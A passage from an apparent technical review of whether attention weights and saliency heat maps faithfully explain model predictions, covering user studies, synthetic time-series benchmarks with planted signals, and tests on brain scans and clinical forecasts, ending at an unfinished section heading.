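Asking people to predict a model's behaviour is a harder test of a heat map than asking whether the map looks sensible. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied whether attention helps people in tasks where it agrees with other measures of importance. They chose image classification because earlier studies had reported such agreement there, but they did not check for it themselves.

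Researchers randomly assigned 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool to nine groups. Everyone saw how a network called VGG-16 had classified photographs of birds. Five groups also saw heat maps, made by a different method for each group. Three others saw other kinds of explanation, such as how a photograph would have to change for the network to choose another species. The ninth group saw no explanations.

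Participants then judged whether the network would classify images correctly. Akula and Zhu measured justified positive trust, the share of correctly classified images that people expected the network to get right, and justified negative trust, the share of misclassified images that they expected it to get wrong. Reliance combines the two, so someone who always trusts the network scores 100% on positive trust and zero on negative trust.

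The heat maps did not significantly improve trust or reliance compared with no explanation, while two of the three alternatives did significantly better than the heat maps. Akula and Zhu don't give the trust and reliance scores, but they report that people rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, and that of the alternatives between 6.1 and 7.4. With about 20 people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit from heat maps.

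The paper's title is also misleading, because VGG-16 has no attention mechanism. The five kinds of "attention" are saliency maps, including LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation. The experiment is evidence about how people use heat maps of images, but it did not test attention weights.

In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) showed people maps of attention weights, averaged over the heads in the last layer of a Transformer that answers questions about images. Participants guessed whether the model would answer correctly, and were right 57.18% of the time without the maps and 56.87% with them.

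People tended to expect a correct answer when the attention fell on a relevant part of the image. But the maps correlated with where humans look about equally whether the model was right (0.32) or wrong (0.31). In one example, the model was asked what kind of truck a photograph showed, and it attended to the truck but answered "pickup" instead of "dump". The map may have shown correctly where the model attended, but people couldn't tell from it that the model would misidentify the truck. Participants predicted the model better when Ray and colleagues added maps of regions likely to cause errors. Those maps came from a separate network trained to predict the model's mistakes, so the improvement wasn't due to attention alone.

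In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), people edited hotel reviews to make a model less confident about whether the reviews were genuine or fake. When the model was a BERT classifier, popular explanations of individual predictions didn't help. People did better when they saw word weights from a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT, perhaps because a list of influential words is easier to apply to a new review than a heat map of an old one.

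People may not notice when an explanation is wrong. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), a study with images of faces, neither accurate nor faulty explanations significantly affected people's accuracy, their trust in the predictions or their understanding of the model. If people respond to both in the same way, their trust is not evidence that an explanation is accurate.

### Faster reading

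The most encouraging results come from legal work. In *Towards Explainable AI*, Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021) tested a tool that summarizes legal complaints and highlights the source text according to the model's attention weights. With the highlighting, two reviewers took an average of 83 seconds to check a summary, compared with 148 without it, and said they trusted the summaries more.

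In *Building a Better Lawyer* (2024), Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues tested the same tool with 206 law students, who answered questions about three complaints. Highlighting alone cut the average time from 1,338 to 941 seconds, or about 30%. Average accuracy was between 85.4% and 87.7% in every group. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which supplied the tool, but a contract guaranteed the university partner's academic freedom.

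It isn't clear how the highlights saved time. *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2023) used scrolling data from the same students and found that highlighting made no significant difference to how they divided their time between parts of a document. In another study, *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*, Branting and colleagues reported that attention highlights did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of 61 people making legal decisions.

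*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) varied the quality of highlights given to crowd workers and found that bad highlights could reduce accuracy. The best highlights made workers faster on two of three datasets, but did not improve accuracy compared with having no highlights.

These experiments can show that people accept a heat map or work better with it, but not that the map accurately reflects what the model relied on. Suppose we replaced the legal summarizer with a model that wrote the same summaries by relying on different passages, but kept the old highlights. The students would see the same screen and work just as fast, even though the highlights would be wrong about the model. The crowd workers' ratings have the same limitation because they depend only on the sentence and the colours.

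Prediction tasks are more closely connected to the model because researchers check people's answers against what the model does. But an accurate map can still fail this test if it leaves out information people need, as the truck example shows.

### Agreement with human-marked words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared plausibility and faithfulness in language models but did not show heat maps to people. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-2, LFM2, two Llama models, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek. The models classified sentiment in short and long film reviews, sorted news by topic, and judged whether one sentence follows from another. Basu and Chakraborty explained each prediction with attention, averaged over all layers and heads, and with gradients.

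The faithfulness test keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, deletes the rest, and measures how much of the prediction remains. In one example, a model gives "positive" a score of 0.78 for the full review, 0.72 for the words "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone, and 0.50 for an empty text. The two words therefore preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the full review's effect on the score. The test then compares this result with the results for 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the explanation beats, so an uninformative explanation should score about 50%.

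Explanations did worse than random, with a win rate below 50%, in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method. Gradients did so in 14 of their 28 combinations and attention in four of its 28. Attention's four failures were all close to chance, with win rates between 44.0% and 49.4%, while the lowest win rate for gradients was 29.5%. On average, attention had a win rate of 64% and gradients 55%.

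The results depended on whether Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other 80% of the tokens or replaced them with tokens from other texts. With replacement, attention's win rate against random fell below 50% in seven combinations. For one Llama model judging sentence pairs, it dropped from 86.4% to 42.6%. Attention usually did better than random in these models, but a single test could give a very misleading impression of how faithful it was.

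Plausibility was measured as the overlap between the top-scoring tokens and the words that human annotators had marked in the sentence pairs. The test covered GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, with 351 to 493 examples for each model and method. The correlation between overlap and win rate ranged from 0.016 to 0.033 for attention and from −0.018 to 0.019 for gradients, so maps that agreed better with the human marks were not detectably more faithful.

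Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that they can't rule out small correlations, since with samples of this size they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.14 or more. Noise in the win rates could also hide a relationship. Overlap with marked words only approximates human judgement, because people might accept a map that highlights different words from the ones annotators chose. Still, the result shows that agreement with human marks can't replace testing faithfulness, at least on this task.

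### Why the risk is greater for time series

Readers of a text can at least suspect that a heat map is wrong when, for example, a film review contains "what a waste of time" and the map highlights "was". According to *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024), people judge heat maps of images by comparing the features that matter to the task with the features that the map highlights.

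Many people can't identify the relevant features of a time series. *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* (2025) points out that people can't understand time series intuitively, as they can images and text. If a map of a machine's vibrations highlights steps 30 to 40, most readers have no idea whether that stretch should matter more than steps 60 to 70. Specialists, such as doctors reading heart traces, may do better with familiar signals, but a model may be useful because it finds patterns that specialists don't know about.

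Heat maps are also harder to interpret when there is a lot of data. A brain scan with 100 regions and 100 time steps has 10,000 values, and a gradient map scores each one. *XAI Methods for Neural Time Series Classification* (2021) warns that heat maps might not suit long series with many channels, and proposes interviewing experts about their needs and then testing explanations with users. Simplifying the series before showing it may help, and *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* found this especially useful for seasonal series, though simplification doesn't make the weights more faithful.

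*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* showed that saliency methods perform poorly on time series. Wrong maps are therefore common in this field, and readers are also less able to catch them.

*Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) warns that comparing maps with the places where people expect the signal can hide spurious correlations. Suppose all the recordings of faulty machines came from a sensor with a faint electrical hum, and the classifier learned to detect the hum. A map that highlighted a jolt in the vibration would look right to an engineer, even though the model had ignored the jolt. A faithful map would highlight parts of the recording that seem unremarkable, and the engineer might reject it. The engineer couldn't tell from the map whether it was wrong, the model had learned the wrong thing, or those parts contained a real sign of the fault that nobody had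 noticed.

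## Does input-cell attention find signals planted in time series?

The engineer with the faulty machines can't judge a heat map because nobody knows where the sign of the fault is. With synthetic data, researchers know where the signal is because they planted it. Ismail and colleagues tested input-cell attention on synthetic data.

### Boxes in noise

Each synthetic series has 100 features and 100 time steps, or 10,000 cells. Every cell starts as random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Ismail and colleagues then choose a rectangular block of cells, called a box, and add 1 to every cell in it for one class or subtract 1 for the other. Everything outside the box is noise in both classes, so a model can learn the class only from the box.

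The box covers steps 0 to 30 in the "early" dataset, 30 to 70 in the "middle" one and 70 to 100 in the "late" one. In the "mixed" dataset, its position varies by series. Other datasets have three smaller boxes, so that different features matter at different times.

A model needs only a few of the box's cells to identify the class. The average of nine cells is about 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1/3, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. A single time step with nine informative features would supply enough cells. A faithful map could therefore leave most of the box blank.

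### Two scores for a map

Let $R_i$ be the gradient score of cell $i$, $x_i$ its value in the series, and $r_i$ a reference that is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. Ismail and colleagues score each map by a distance $D$, where lower is better, and a weighted Jaccard similarity $J$, where higher is better:

$$D=\frac{\sum_i|r_i-R_i|}{\sum_i r_i},\qquad J=\frac{\sum_i\min(|x_i|,R_i)}{\sum_i\max(|x_i|,R_i)} .$$

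They call $D$ a normalized Euclidean distance, although the formula adds up absolute differences. A blank map has a distance of 1. If no gradient score exceeds 1, the distance equals 1 minus the total saliency inside the box, plus the total outside it, with both totals divided by the number of cells in the box. A distance below 1 then means that more saliency falls inside the box than outside.

The Jaccard score is harder to defend because it compares the map with the series itself, including the noise. By a rough calculation, if the box fills a fifth of the series, a map identical to the reference would score only about 0.17, while a flat map with 0.5 in every cell would score about 0.43. The flat map would have a very poor distance of 2.5, so the two scores are more useful together.

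Both scores also depend on the size of the gradients. Doubling every value in a map with small values improves the distance from 0.89 to 0.78, even though the ranking of the cells stays the same. Two architectures may therefore score differently partly because one has larger gradients.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Ismail and colleagues' paper raised some of these doubts. The reviewer found the reference value of 1 arbitrary, since a cell with a gradient above 1 is penalized even though it is clearly important, and saw no reason why a map should resemble the series. The reviewer also pointed out that weighted Jaccard similarity is meant for non-negative values, but the published formula avoids this problem by taking the absolute value of the series. After reading the reply, the reviewer understood the intuition behind the scores but still thought the paper explained it poorly.

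### The results

The table gives the Jaccard score and then the model's accuracy in percent. Max pooling takes the largest value over time for each entry of the hidden state. Self-attention here means attention over the hidden states.

| Model | Early box | Middle box | Late box | Mixed boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000, 53.4 | 0.000, 98.6 | 0.019, 100 | 0.000, 49.1 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.000, 50.7 | 0.000, 53.2 | 0.013, 100 | 0.000, 51.5 |
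| LSTM with max pooling | 0.002, 99.9 | 0.001, 100 | 0.002, 100 | 0.003, 100 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 0.048, 100 | 0.048, 100 | 0.045, 100 | 0.060, 100 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103, 100 | 0.124, 100 | 0.110, 100 | 0.104, 77.6 |
| LSTM with both kinds of attention | 0.124, 100 | 0.014, 99.9 | 0.014, 100 | 0.014, 100 |

Input-cell attention had a higher Jaccard score and a lower (better) distance than self-attention on all four datasets. On the middle box, the distances were 0.891 for input-cell attention, 0.963 for self-attention and 1.003 for the plain LSTM. Input-cell attention also did better when the informative features were split among three boxes.

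These scores are for gradient maps. Ismail and colleagues did not compare the attention weights with the box, so the results don't show whether the weights are higher inside it.

The plain LSTM's accuracy on the early and mixed boxes was about 50%, which is what guessing gives with two classes, so it had learned practically nothing about them. A blank map is a reasonable description of a model that ignores the signal, so the LSTM's zeros aren't evidence that its gradient maps hide what it learned.

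The bidirectional LSTM's failure on the early box is surprising, since one of its two networks runs backwards and reads that box last. Perhaps the classifier used only the outputs at the final time step, where the backward network has processed just one input.

The middle box is the clearest test because the LSTM classified 98.6% of the series correctly, and the information could only have come from steps 30 to 70. On the sample that Ismail and colleagues show, its gradient map highlights only the last few steps, which contain only noise. The map may correctly show that the output is most sensitive to small changes there, as in the earlier example of the stored alarm, but it is wrong about where the evidence came from.

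On the late box, by contrast, the LSTM's low score of 0.019 could partly reflect the network's actual use of few cells. The last few steps lie inside the box and contain enough evidence to classify the series, so the network may not have needed the rest. With max pooling, gradients pass only through the time steps at which some entry of the hidden state reaches its maximum, so a nearly blank map could likewise reflect a model that relies on few cells, but it could also reflect small gradients or a failure of the gradient method. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

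### Where input-cell attention did worse

On the mixed boxes, input-cell attention was only 77.6% accurate, compared with 100% for self-attention. A model could classify almost every example correctly by adding up the whole series, without finding the box. The sum of all 10,000 cells has a standard deviation of 100, and a box of just 500 cells moves it up or down by 500. Equal attention weights would give the LSTM the averages it needs to compute this sum, so the design allows an easy solution that training did not produce.

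Ismail and colleagues report one accuracy per model, with no spread over repeated training runs, so the failure may have been due to chance. Still, someone choosing a model by its Jaccard score would have picked the one that got more than a fifth of the series wrong.

Combining the two kinds of attention also does not consistently help. On the middle box, adding self-attention to input-cell attention lowered the Jaccard score from 0.124 to 0.014 and barely changed accuracy. On the early box, it raised the score from 0.103 to 0.124. Averaging the hidden states instead of attending to them also gave low scores, 0.029 on the middle box and 0.003 on the late one.

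Ismail and colleagues don't explain this, but the equations suggest a reason. With input-cell attention alone, the prediction depends on the last hidden state. Self-attention or averaging makes it depend directly on all 100 hidden states, each of which received its own average of the inputs so far. The first input is in all of those averages and the last is in only one, so the gradients favour early inputs, just as summed attention weights do. The drop on the middle box is steeper than this bias would produce, so there may be other causes.

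### Moving boxes and handwritten digits

To isolate the effect of timing, Ismail and colleagues made five more datasets that differ only in when the box starts and ends. The scores of the plain and bidirectional LSTMs rose above zero only for late boxes. The scores for self-attention and input-cell attention hardly depended on the box's position, and input-cell attention scored higher throughout.

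To get signals with a less regular shape, they also turned images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset into time series. Each image has 28 rows of 28 pixels. The model reads one row per time step, from top to bottom, with each pixel as a feature. The task was to distinguish the digits 1, 6 and 7, which share some strokes but differ at different heights. The top bar of a 7 appears in the early time steps, and the loop of a 6 appears in the middle and later ones.

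The LSTM's maps faded towards the top of the image, while the maps for input-cell attention highlighted strokes at several heights. This evidence is weaker than the box results because Ismail and colleagues did not plant the strokes as the only source of information, and they judged the maps by eye without scoring them. A reader can see that a map follows the shape of a 7, but not whether the model used the highlighted strokes.

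### A benchmark of 70 datasets

The noise in the box datasets had no structure over time, and the reviewer noted that the informative steps were always adjacent, whereas real events can be brief and far apart. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* addressed some of these limits in 2020 with 70 synthetic datasets of 50 features by 50 time steps.

The datasets combine ten arrangements of the signal with seven kinds of background. In some arrangements, the signal fills a large or small box in a fixed or moving position. In others, only a few features or a few time steps are informative, as in a brief anomaly. In two arrangements, the classes differ only in when the signal occurs or which features carry it. The backgrounds include plain noise, noisy sine waves, and processes in which each value depends on earlier ones.

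The study compared an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a Transformer, and a temporal convolutional network, which applies learned filters to stretches of the series. It applied ten saliency methods to them, including gradients, Integrated Gradients, and several that remove or shuffle inputs, and used a random ranking as a control.

For each map, the benchmark selects the highest-scoring cells until they account for a chosen percentage of the total saliency. It replaces those cells with new values from the background process and measures how far accuracy falls. In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021), Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo found that accuracy curves for MNIST digits depended on how they removed the most salient pixels: painting them black like the background, using the average pixel value, or using the average value and retraining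 the model. They concluded that such tests may be unreliable unless researchers know what uninformative data looks like, which they do for synthetic series.

The benchmark then compares the selected cells with the planted, or informative, cells. Precision is the share of the selected cells' saliency that is on informative cells. Recall is the share of the informative cells' total saliency that is on selected cells. Suppose the selected cells have a total saliency of 1.0, of which 0.8 is on informative cells, and the informative cells left out have 0.2. Precision is then 0.8/1.0 = 0.8, and recall is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8.

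Recall counts saliency instead of cells, so an informative cell with a score of zero doesn't lower recall. A map that marks one cell of the box and nothing else has perfect recall. Unlike the 2019 scores, this is fair to a model that needs only a few cells, but it means high recall doesn't show that a map has found the whole signal. Precision is more useful, because noise cells contain no evidence about the class, whichever informative cells the model uses.

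Architecture affected both measures more than the choice of saliency method did. Most methods were better at finding the right time steps than the right features. When a time step contained an informative feature, the maps often highlighted nearly all the features at that step. For a brain scan, such a map might correctly show when something important happened but mislead readers about which regions were involved.

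The methods whose selected inputs reduced accuracy fastest when deleted usually had the lowest precision and recall. A deletion test alone could therefore have favoured the wrong explanations.

The failures seem to depend on how the data is presented to the model. The maps highlighted the informative cells when an ordinary convolutional network treated the whole series as an image, and when a temporal convolutional network received all the values as a single long series. The problem appeared when time and features were separate dimensions, and the study does not give the mathematical reason.

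Reviewers of *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* disagreed about how far these results apply to real recordings. One objected that six of the seven datasets in the submitted version were really images with one axis labelled as time. The published version has more realistic backgrounds, but it still generates each feature independently, whereas readings from a machine's sensors tend to change together. The meta-reviewer liked the idea of using the benchmark as a "unit test" and agreed that the results might not carry over to real data. That seems the right way to use it, because a method that can't find an obvious planted signal deserves little trust, but one that can may still fail on real data.

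### Temporal saliency rescaling

Since the maps were better at finding time steps than features, the benchmark study proposed scoring the two separately. Temporal saliency rescaling works with any saliency method:

1. Compute the ordinary map $R(X)$ for the series $X$.
2. Set every feature at one time step to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes over all cells. This total is the time score of that step. Repeat for every step.
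3. For each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, set one feature at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way. This gives a feature score. At all other steps the feature scores are zero.
4. Multiply the time score by the feature score to get the new value of each cell.

For a temporal convolutional network, this raised the combined area under the precision and recall curves for plain gradients from 0.331 to 0.399 on the middle box and from 0.225 to 0.335 on the moving box. Most other methods also improved, but SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP, which both add noise to the input, did not.

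Rescaling clearly improved the maps, but they were still not very good. More than 35% of the cells are informative in a normal-sized box, so even a random map should have a precision of at least 0.35. On the middle box, rescaling raised the area under the precision curve from 0.328 for plain gradients to 0.381, which may be only slightly better than chance.

Rescaling is also slow. If five of the 50 steps pass the threshold, it needs about 50 + 5 × 50 = 300 additional maps for each series, and without a threshold it needs 2,550. The study includes a faster version that needs only 100 because it scores each time step once and each feature once. One reviewer complained that the paper gave no guidance on choosing the threshold, and others complained that it gave no theory of why the original methods fail.

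The definition has a further weakness because the time score measures changes in the explanation instead of changes in the prediction. In a linear model, the gradient is the same for every input, so setting a time step to zero would leave the gradient map unchanged. Every rescaled score would then be zero, even for the step that decided the class. The networks in the benchmark aren't linear, but a network that behaves almost linearly near a given series could have the same problem.

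Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo later changed the training instead, repeatedly masking the inputs with the smallest gradients and penalizing the model if its output changed. This improved precision and recall on the synthetic series and reduced vanishing saliency in recurrent networks. Input-cell attention is therefore not the only way to get clearer gradient maps from an LSTM.

### Planted signals and attention weights in 2026

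Tests with planted signals are now common, but Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, points out that each study builds its own. His software package generates series with signals at recorded positions and calculates standard scores, which should make results easier to compare. Two other 2026 papers show why the details of such tests matter.

In *AnchorMoE*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that cuts a series into short patches and sends each patch to a few specialized subnetworks. The prediction is the exact sum of the patches' contributions, so the explanation is part of the computation. They planted short waves and bumps in noise, and in two of their four datasets they added strong distractors unrelated to the class.

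They scored each explanation by the area under its precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of positions that are informative. With one distractor, AnchorMoE scored 0.799, Integrated Gradients 0.734, plain gradients 0.512 and a random ranking 0.392. On a dataset with one planted pattern and no distractors, AnchorMoE scored 0.584, while plain gradients scored 0.148, lower than the random ranking's 0.199.

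That last result isn't necessarily a failure of the gradients. The dataset also contains a weak class-dependent shift along one channel, which Xie and colleagues deliberately left out of the reference. A model could use the shift to classify the series, and a faithful map of that model would score lower for highlighting it. Xie and colleagues describe attention as a contested explanation but did not test it.

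*TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) did test attention. Its own model describes each short segment of a series with a learned vector and with counts of how often values fall into certain ranges. The model multiplies the two descriptions, sums the products over all segments and passes the result to a linear output layer, so each segment's contribution can be traced.

They used four datasets in which the informative time steps are known. In FreqSum, two of the six features contain a fast wave for 100 of the 500 steps, and the class depends on whether the two frequencies add up to more than 60. In the two SeqComb datasets, one with a single feature and one with several, the class depends on which combination of rising and falling stretches the series contains. In LowVar, the class depends on which channel has a stretch with unusually little variation. The table gives the area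 under the precision-recall curve.

| Explanation | FreqSum | SeqComb, one feature | SeqComb, several features | LowVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Transformer attention | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Transformer attention × gradient | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| TimeSliver | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The Transformer's attention weights did no better than chance at locating the signals. The model had learned them, since it classified 95% of the FreqSum series and nearly all of the others correctly.

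Multiplying the weights by their gradients helped a lot, but most of the improvement may have come from the gradients. Grad-CAM, a gradient method that Pandey and colleagues applied to a convolutional network with no attention, had almost the same scores (0.64, 0.61, 0.61 and 0.55). Testing gradients alone on the Transformer would have shown whether they were responsible for most of the improvement.

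TimeSliver's localization can get much worse with little change in its accuracy. When Pandey and colleagues replaced the counts with a transformed version of the raw values, accuracy on FreqSum fell from 0.93 to 0.91, while the localization score fell from 0.94 to 0.66.

Attention sometimes does better. *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention* (2025) reports that the attention weights of PatchTST, a Transformer for forecasting, roughly followed the important time steps in synthetic data, although its forecasts were not very good. The weights of iTransformer, another forecasting model, did not follow them. iTransformer attends to whole variables instead of time steps, so its weights were unlikely to show when something happened.

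None of these newer tests includes the weights of input-cell attention, and the Transformer results don't apply directly because a Transformer's later layers average vectors that already mix several time steps. But given the scoring formula, input-cell attention would probably have trouble with some of the same data. In the SeqComb dataset with one feature, the class depends on rises and falls, which the final weights can't tell apart. The 2019 boxes were much easier in this respect, because a single time step inside a box looks different from noise.

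## Evidence from real recordings

Researchers can't plant the decisive signal in an existing brain scan or heart trace, so they need another way to tell whether an explanation is right. Ismail and colleagues used the parts of brain scans recorded while volunteers rested between tasks, because a recording of someone at rest shouldn't reveal which task they have just done.

### Brain scans with a rest period

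The scans came from the Human Connectome Project, a public collection, and covered 360 brain regions. Ismail and colleagues used scans from 566 people for training and from 183 for testing. The models had to distinguish a gambling task, in which volunteers guessed the number on a hidden card, from a memory task with pictures. Each series had 38 time steps recorded during the task, followed by 10 during rest.

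Models trained on the rest steps alone did no better than chance. This check matters because the scanner measures blood flow, which lags behind brain activity by several seconds, so traces of the task could have lasted into the rest period.

Ismail and colleagues then trained models on the whole series, used gradients to score every region at every time step, and removed the 10% of values with the highest scores.

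| Model tested | Values removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Its own top 10% | 2% |
| LSTM | Top 10% for the model with input-cell attention | 6% |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | Its own top 10% | 9.5% |

More than 70% of the LSTM's top values came from the rest period, which makes up only 21% of the series. In the synthetic data, the last few steps of the late boxes contained evidence, but here the control showed that the rest period alone does not identify the task.

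Rest could still be useful as a baseline. Suppose a region reads 5 during both tasks, but people's resting levels differ. A reading of 5 followed by 4 at rest would be a rise above baseline, and a reading of 5 followed by 6 would be a drop below it. A model could use that difference even though the resting values alone don't indicate the task. But removing the LSTM's top values had little effect, so this is probably not the main explanation.

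The two LSTM rows are the most useful comparison because the 2% and the 6% come from the same kind of model, whereas the 9.5% could simply mean that the model with input-cell attention is easier to disrupt. The LSTM depended more on the values highlighted in another model's map than on those highlighted in its own, so its own map was a poor guide to what it used.

Ismail and colleagues report no result for removing 10% of the values at random. A random selection would include about 1,370 values from the task period, while the LSTM's selection included at most about 520. Random removal might therefore have hurt the LSTM's performance more than removing its supposedly most important values did. It might also have accounted for part of the 6%.

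All of these results concern gradients, although a reviewer of Ismail and colleagues' paper asked to see the attention matrices. The rest period would have allowed a simple test of the weights. Equal attention at the last step would put 21% of the weight on rest, so a model that had learned to ignore rest should put much less there. Another reviewer thought the experiment added nothing to the synthetic ones. That seems too harsh, because real brain activity is far less regular than the boxes in noise used there.

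### Masking the most attended measurements

*CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) tests attention weights directly in a model that forecasts the next measurements in irregular series. In intensive-care records, for example, a monitor may record heart rate every few minutes, while staff may check liver function once a day. For each variable, the model keeps the latest value, the time since it was measured, and the slope between the last two values. Attention then averages over variables, not over time, so a weight shows how much the forecast of one variable draws on another.

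Following Serrano and Smith's erasure method, they set the three largest weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and measured the change in squared error. They then repeated the test with the three smallest weights. They evaluated forecasts on five datasets but reported this test only for Physionet, which has 37 variables from hospital patients.

| Weights masked | Change in mean squared error | 95% interval |
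|---|---|---|
| Three largest | +0.0417 | 0.0415 to 0.0420 |
| Three smallest | −0.0000112 | −0.0000119 to −0.0000105 |

Masking the three largest weights raised the model's error on this dataset to roughly 19 times its normal value of about 0.0023. The effect differed greatly between variables. The error for oxygen saturation rose by a factor of 131, but the error for troponin I, a marker of heart damage, rose by only 19%.

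Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights "are indeed faithful". The test does show that the forecasts depend on the heavily weighted variables. But much of the contrast between the two rows is arithmetic. As with leaving out a single word, masking variables with a total weight of $w$ changes the average by

$$\frac{w}{1-w}\,(c-c_S),$$

where $c$ is the original average and $c_S$ is the weighted average of the masked variables alone. In one forecast of creatinine, a measure of kidney function, the top three variables had 91% of the weight, so the fraction is about 10. If the bottom three had 0.1% between them, it would be 0.001. Masking the top three would then have a far larger effect almost regardless of what the variables contained.

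The rescaling also produces averages that never occurred in training. In the creatinine example, it multiplies each remaining weight by 11. The masked model's error of about 0.044 is four times the highest error among the 13 other models compared, which suggests that masking did more than remove information. Unlike Serrano and Smith, Joshi and Hauskrecht didn't compare attention with random or gradient rankings, so their result doesn't show that attention ranks the variables better than another method would.

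The narrow intervals also understate the uncertainty. They come from resampling individual predictions, although many predictions belong to the same patient. They also describe only one trained model, so they don't show how much the result would change after retraining.

A more serious limit follows from how the model computes the weights. When it forecasts variable $f$ from the latest values, the weight on variable $g$ is

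$$\alpha_{f,g}\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{q_f\cdot k_g}{\sqrt D}\right),\qquad k_g=\sin(w_g\delta_g+b_g)+u_g ,$$

where $q_f$ is a learned vector for $f$, $\delta_g$ is the time from the last measurement of $g$ to the moment of the forecast, $u_g$ depends on whether anyone has measured $g$ yet, and $D$ is the number of entries in each vector. The measured values appear nowhere in the formula. The weights on slopes have the same form, so they don't depend on the slopes either.

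This undermines Joshi and Hauskrecht's clinical interpretation of one example. The model correctly predicted that a patient's lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, would increase further from 16.96. The largest weight was on bicarbonate, and they relate this weight to the acid balance of a critically ill patient. But a patient with normal lactate and the same measurement times would get exactly the same weights. The weights can reflect illness only indirectly, through measurement times, because staff measure sicker patients more often.

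The model also adds the latest value of the target variable to the forecast, outside the attention mechanism. In the lactate example, the forecast was 21.33, of which 16.96 was the latest value, 4.13 came from attention to recent values and 0.24 from attention to slopes. The heat map therefore covers only the 4.37 that came from attention, about a fifth of the forecast.

### When the least attended inputs matter more

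Comparing the largest attention weights with the smallest can also give evidence against attention as an explanation. *NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) explained forecasts by MOMENT, a large model pretrained on many time series, on four datasets: ETTh1 (industrial monitoring), Exchange (currencies), ILI (flu-like illness) and Weather. Each explanation ranked the last 128 time steps, or lags, by their importance to forecasts up to 72 steps ahead.

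The test replaces the top-ranked lags with the dataset's average value. An explanation passes at a forecast step if this replacement changes the forecast by more than a minimum amount and by clearly more than replacing either random or bottom-ranked lags does. A separate score, the gap, is the average effect of replacing top-ranked lags minus the average effect of replacing bottom-ranked ones. The table gives the pass rate in percent, then the gap.

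| Explanation | ETTh1 | Exchange | ILI | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.9, 0.002 | 17.3, 0.001 | 17.0, −0.003 | 7.4, 0.000 |
| Attention | 21.8, −0.087 | 13.3, −0.090 | 15.6, 0.015 | 54.2, −0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 83.8, 0.193 | 83.8, 0.134 | 76.1, 0.168 | 48.5, 0.048 |
| TimeSHAP | 99.1, 0.343 | 67.6, 0.222 | 44.4, 0.028 | 64.8, 0.060 |
| Latent trajectory | 99.1, 0.392 | 88.9, 0.255 | 67.1, 0.116 | 96.3, 0.145 |
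| Latent trajectory with a simple local model | 96.8, 0.313 | 59.9, 0.150 | 50.6, 0.081 | 72.1, 0.075 |

TimeSHAP estimates importance by removing parts of the series and using Shapley values to divide the credit among them. Attention did much worse than the perturbation and gradient methods on three datasets. Its gap was also negative on three datasets, meaning that removing the lags with the smallest attention weights changed the forecast more than removing those with the largest.

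On ETTh1, removing the most attended lags had an average effect of 0.229, twice the 0.115 for random lags. But the gap between the most and least attended lags implies an effect of 0.316 for the least attended, which a comparison with random removal alone would have hidden. Perhaps neighbouring lags get similar weights, so removing the most or least attended lags takes out whole stretches of the series. Random removal would instead leave neighbours from which the model can recover much of what is missing.

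Li and colleagues report using normalized attention weights but don't explain how they combined them across heads and layers. Another way of combining them might have done better, so the result is evidence against only one kind of attention map for one model.

Their own method also needs a closer look, because it seems to offer what attention lacks: an explanation based on the model's latent states. It slides a window along the series, records the model's internal vector $Z_\tau$ for each window, and measures how far the vector moves at each step, $m_\tau=\lVert Z_{\tau+1}-Z_\tau\rVert$. The score of lag $j$ for a forecast $h$ steps ahead is

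$$S(j,h)=\sum_{a=0}^{j-1}m_{t-1-a}\,e^{-a/s_h},$$

where $t$ is the last window and $s_h$ sets how quickly older movements lose influence. No term is negative, so each additional lag can only raise the score. As published, the formula therefore ranks the lags in the same order for every series, with the oldest at the top, whatever the latent states do.

The heat map in the paper instead has its highest scores on the most recent lags, so the software may number the lags in reverse. In that case the method would always select the latest values, and a rule that ignored the model would pass the same tests. The method's high scores on those tests would then show that recent values matter most in these forecasts, as expected, but not that movements in latent space reveal which values matter.

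### Attention rollout on a pump

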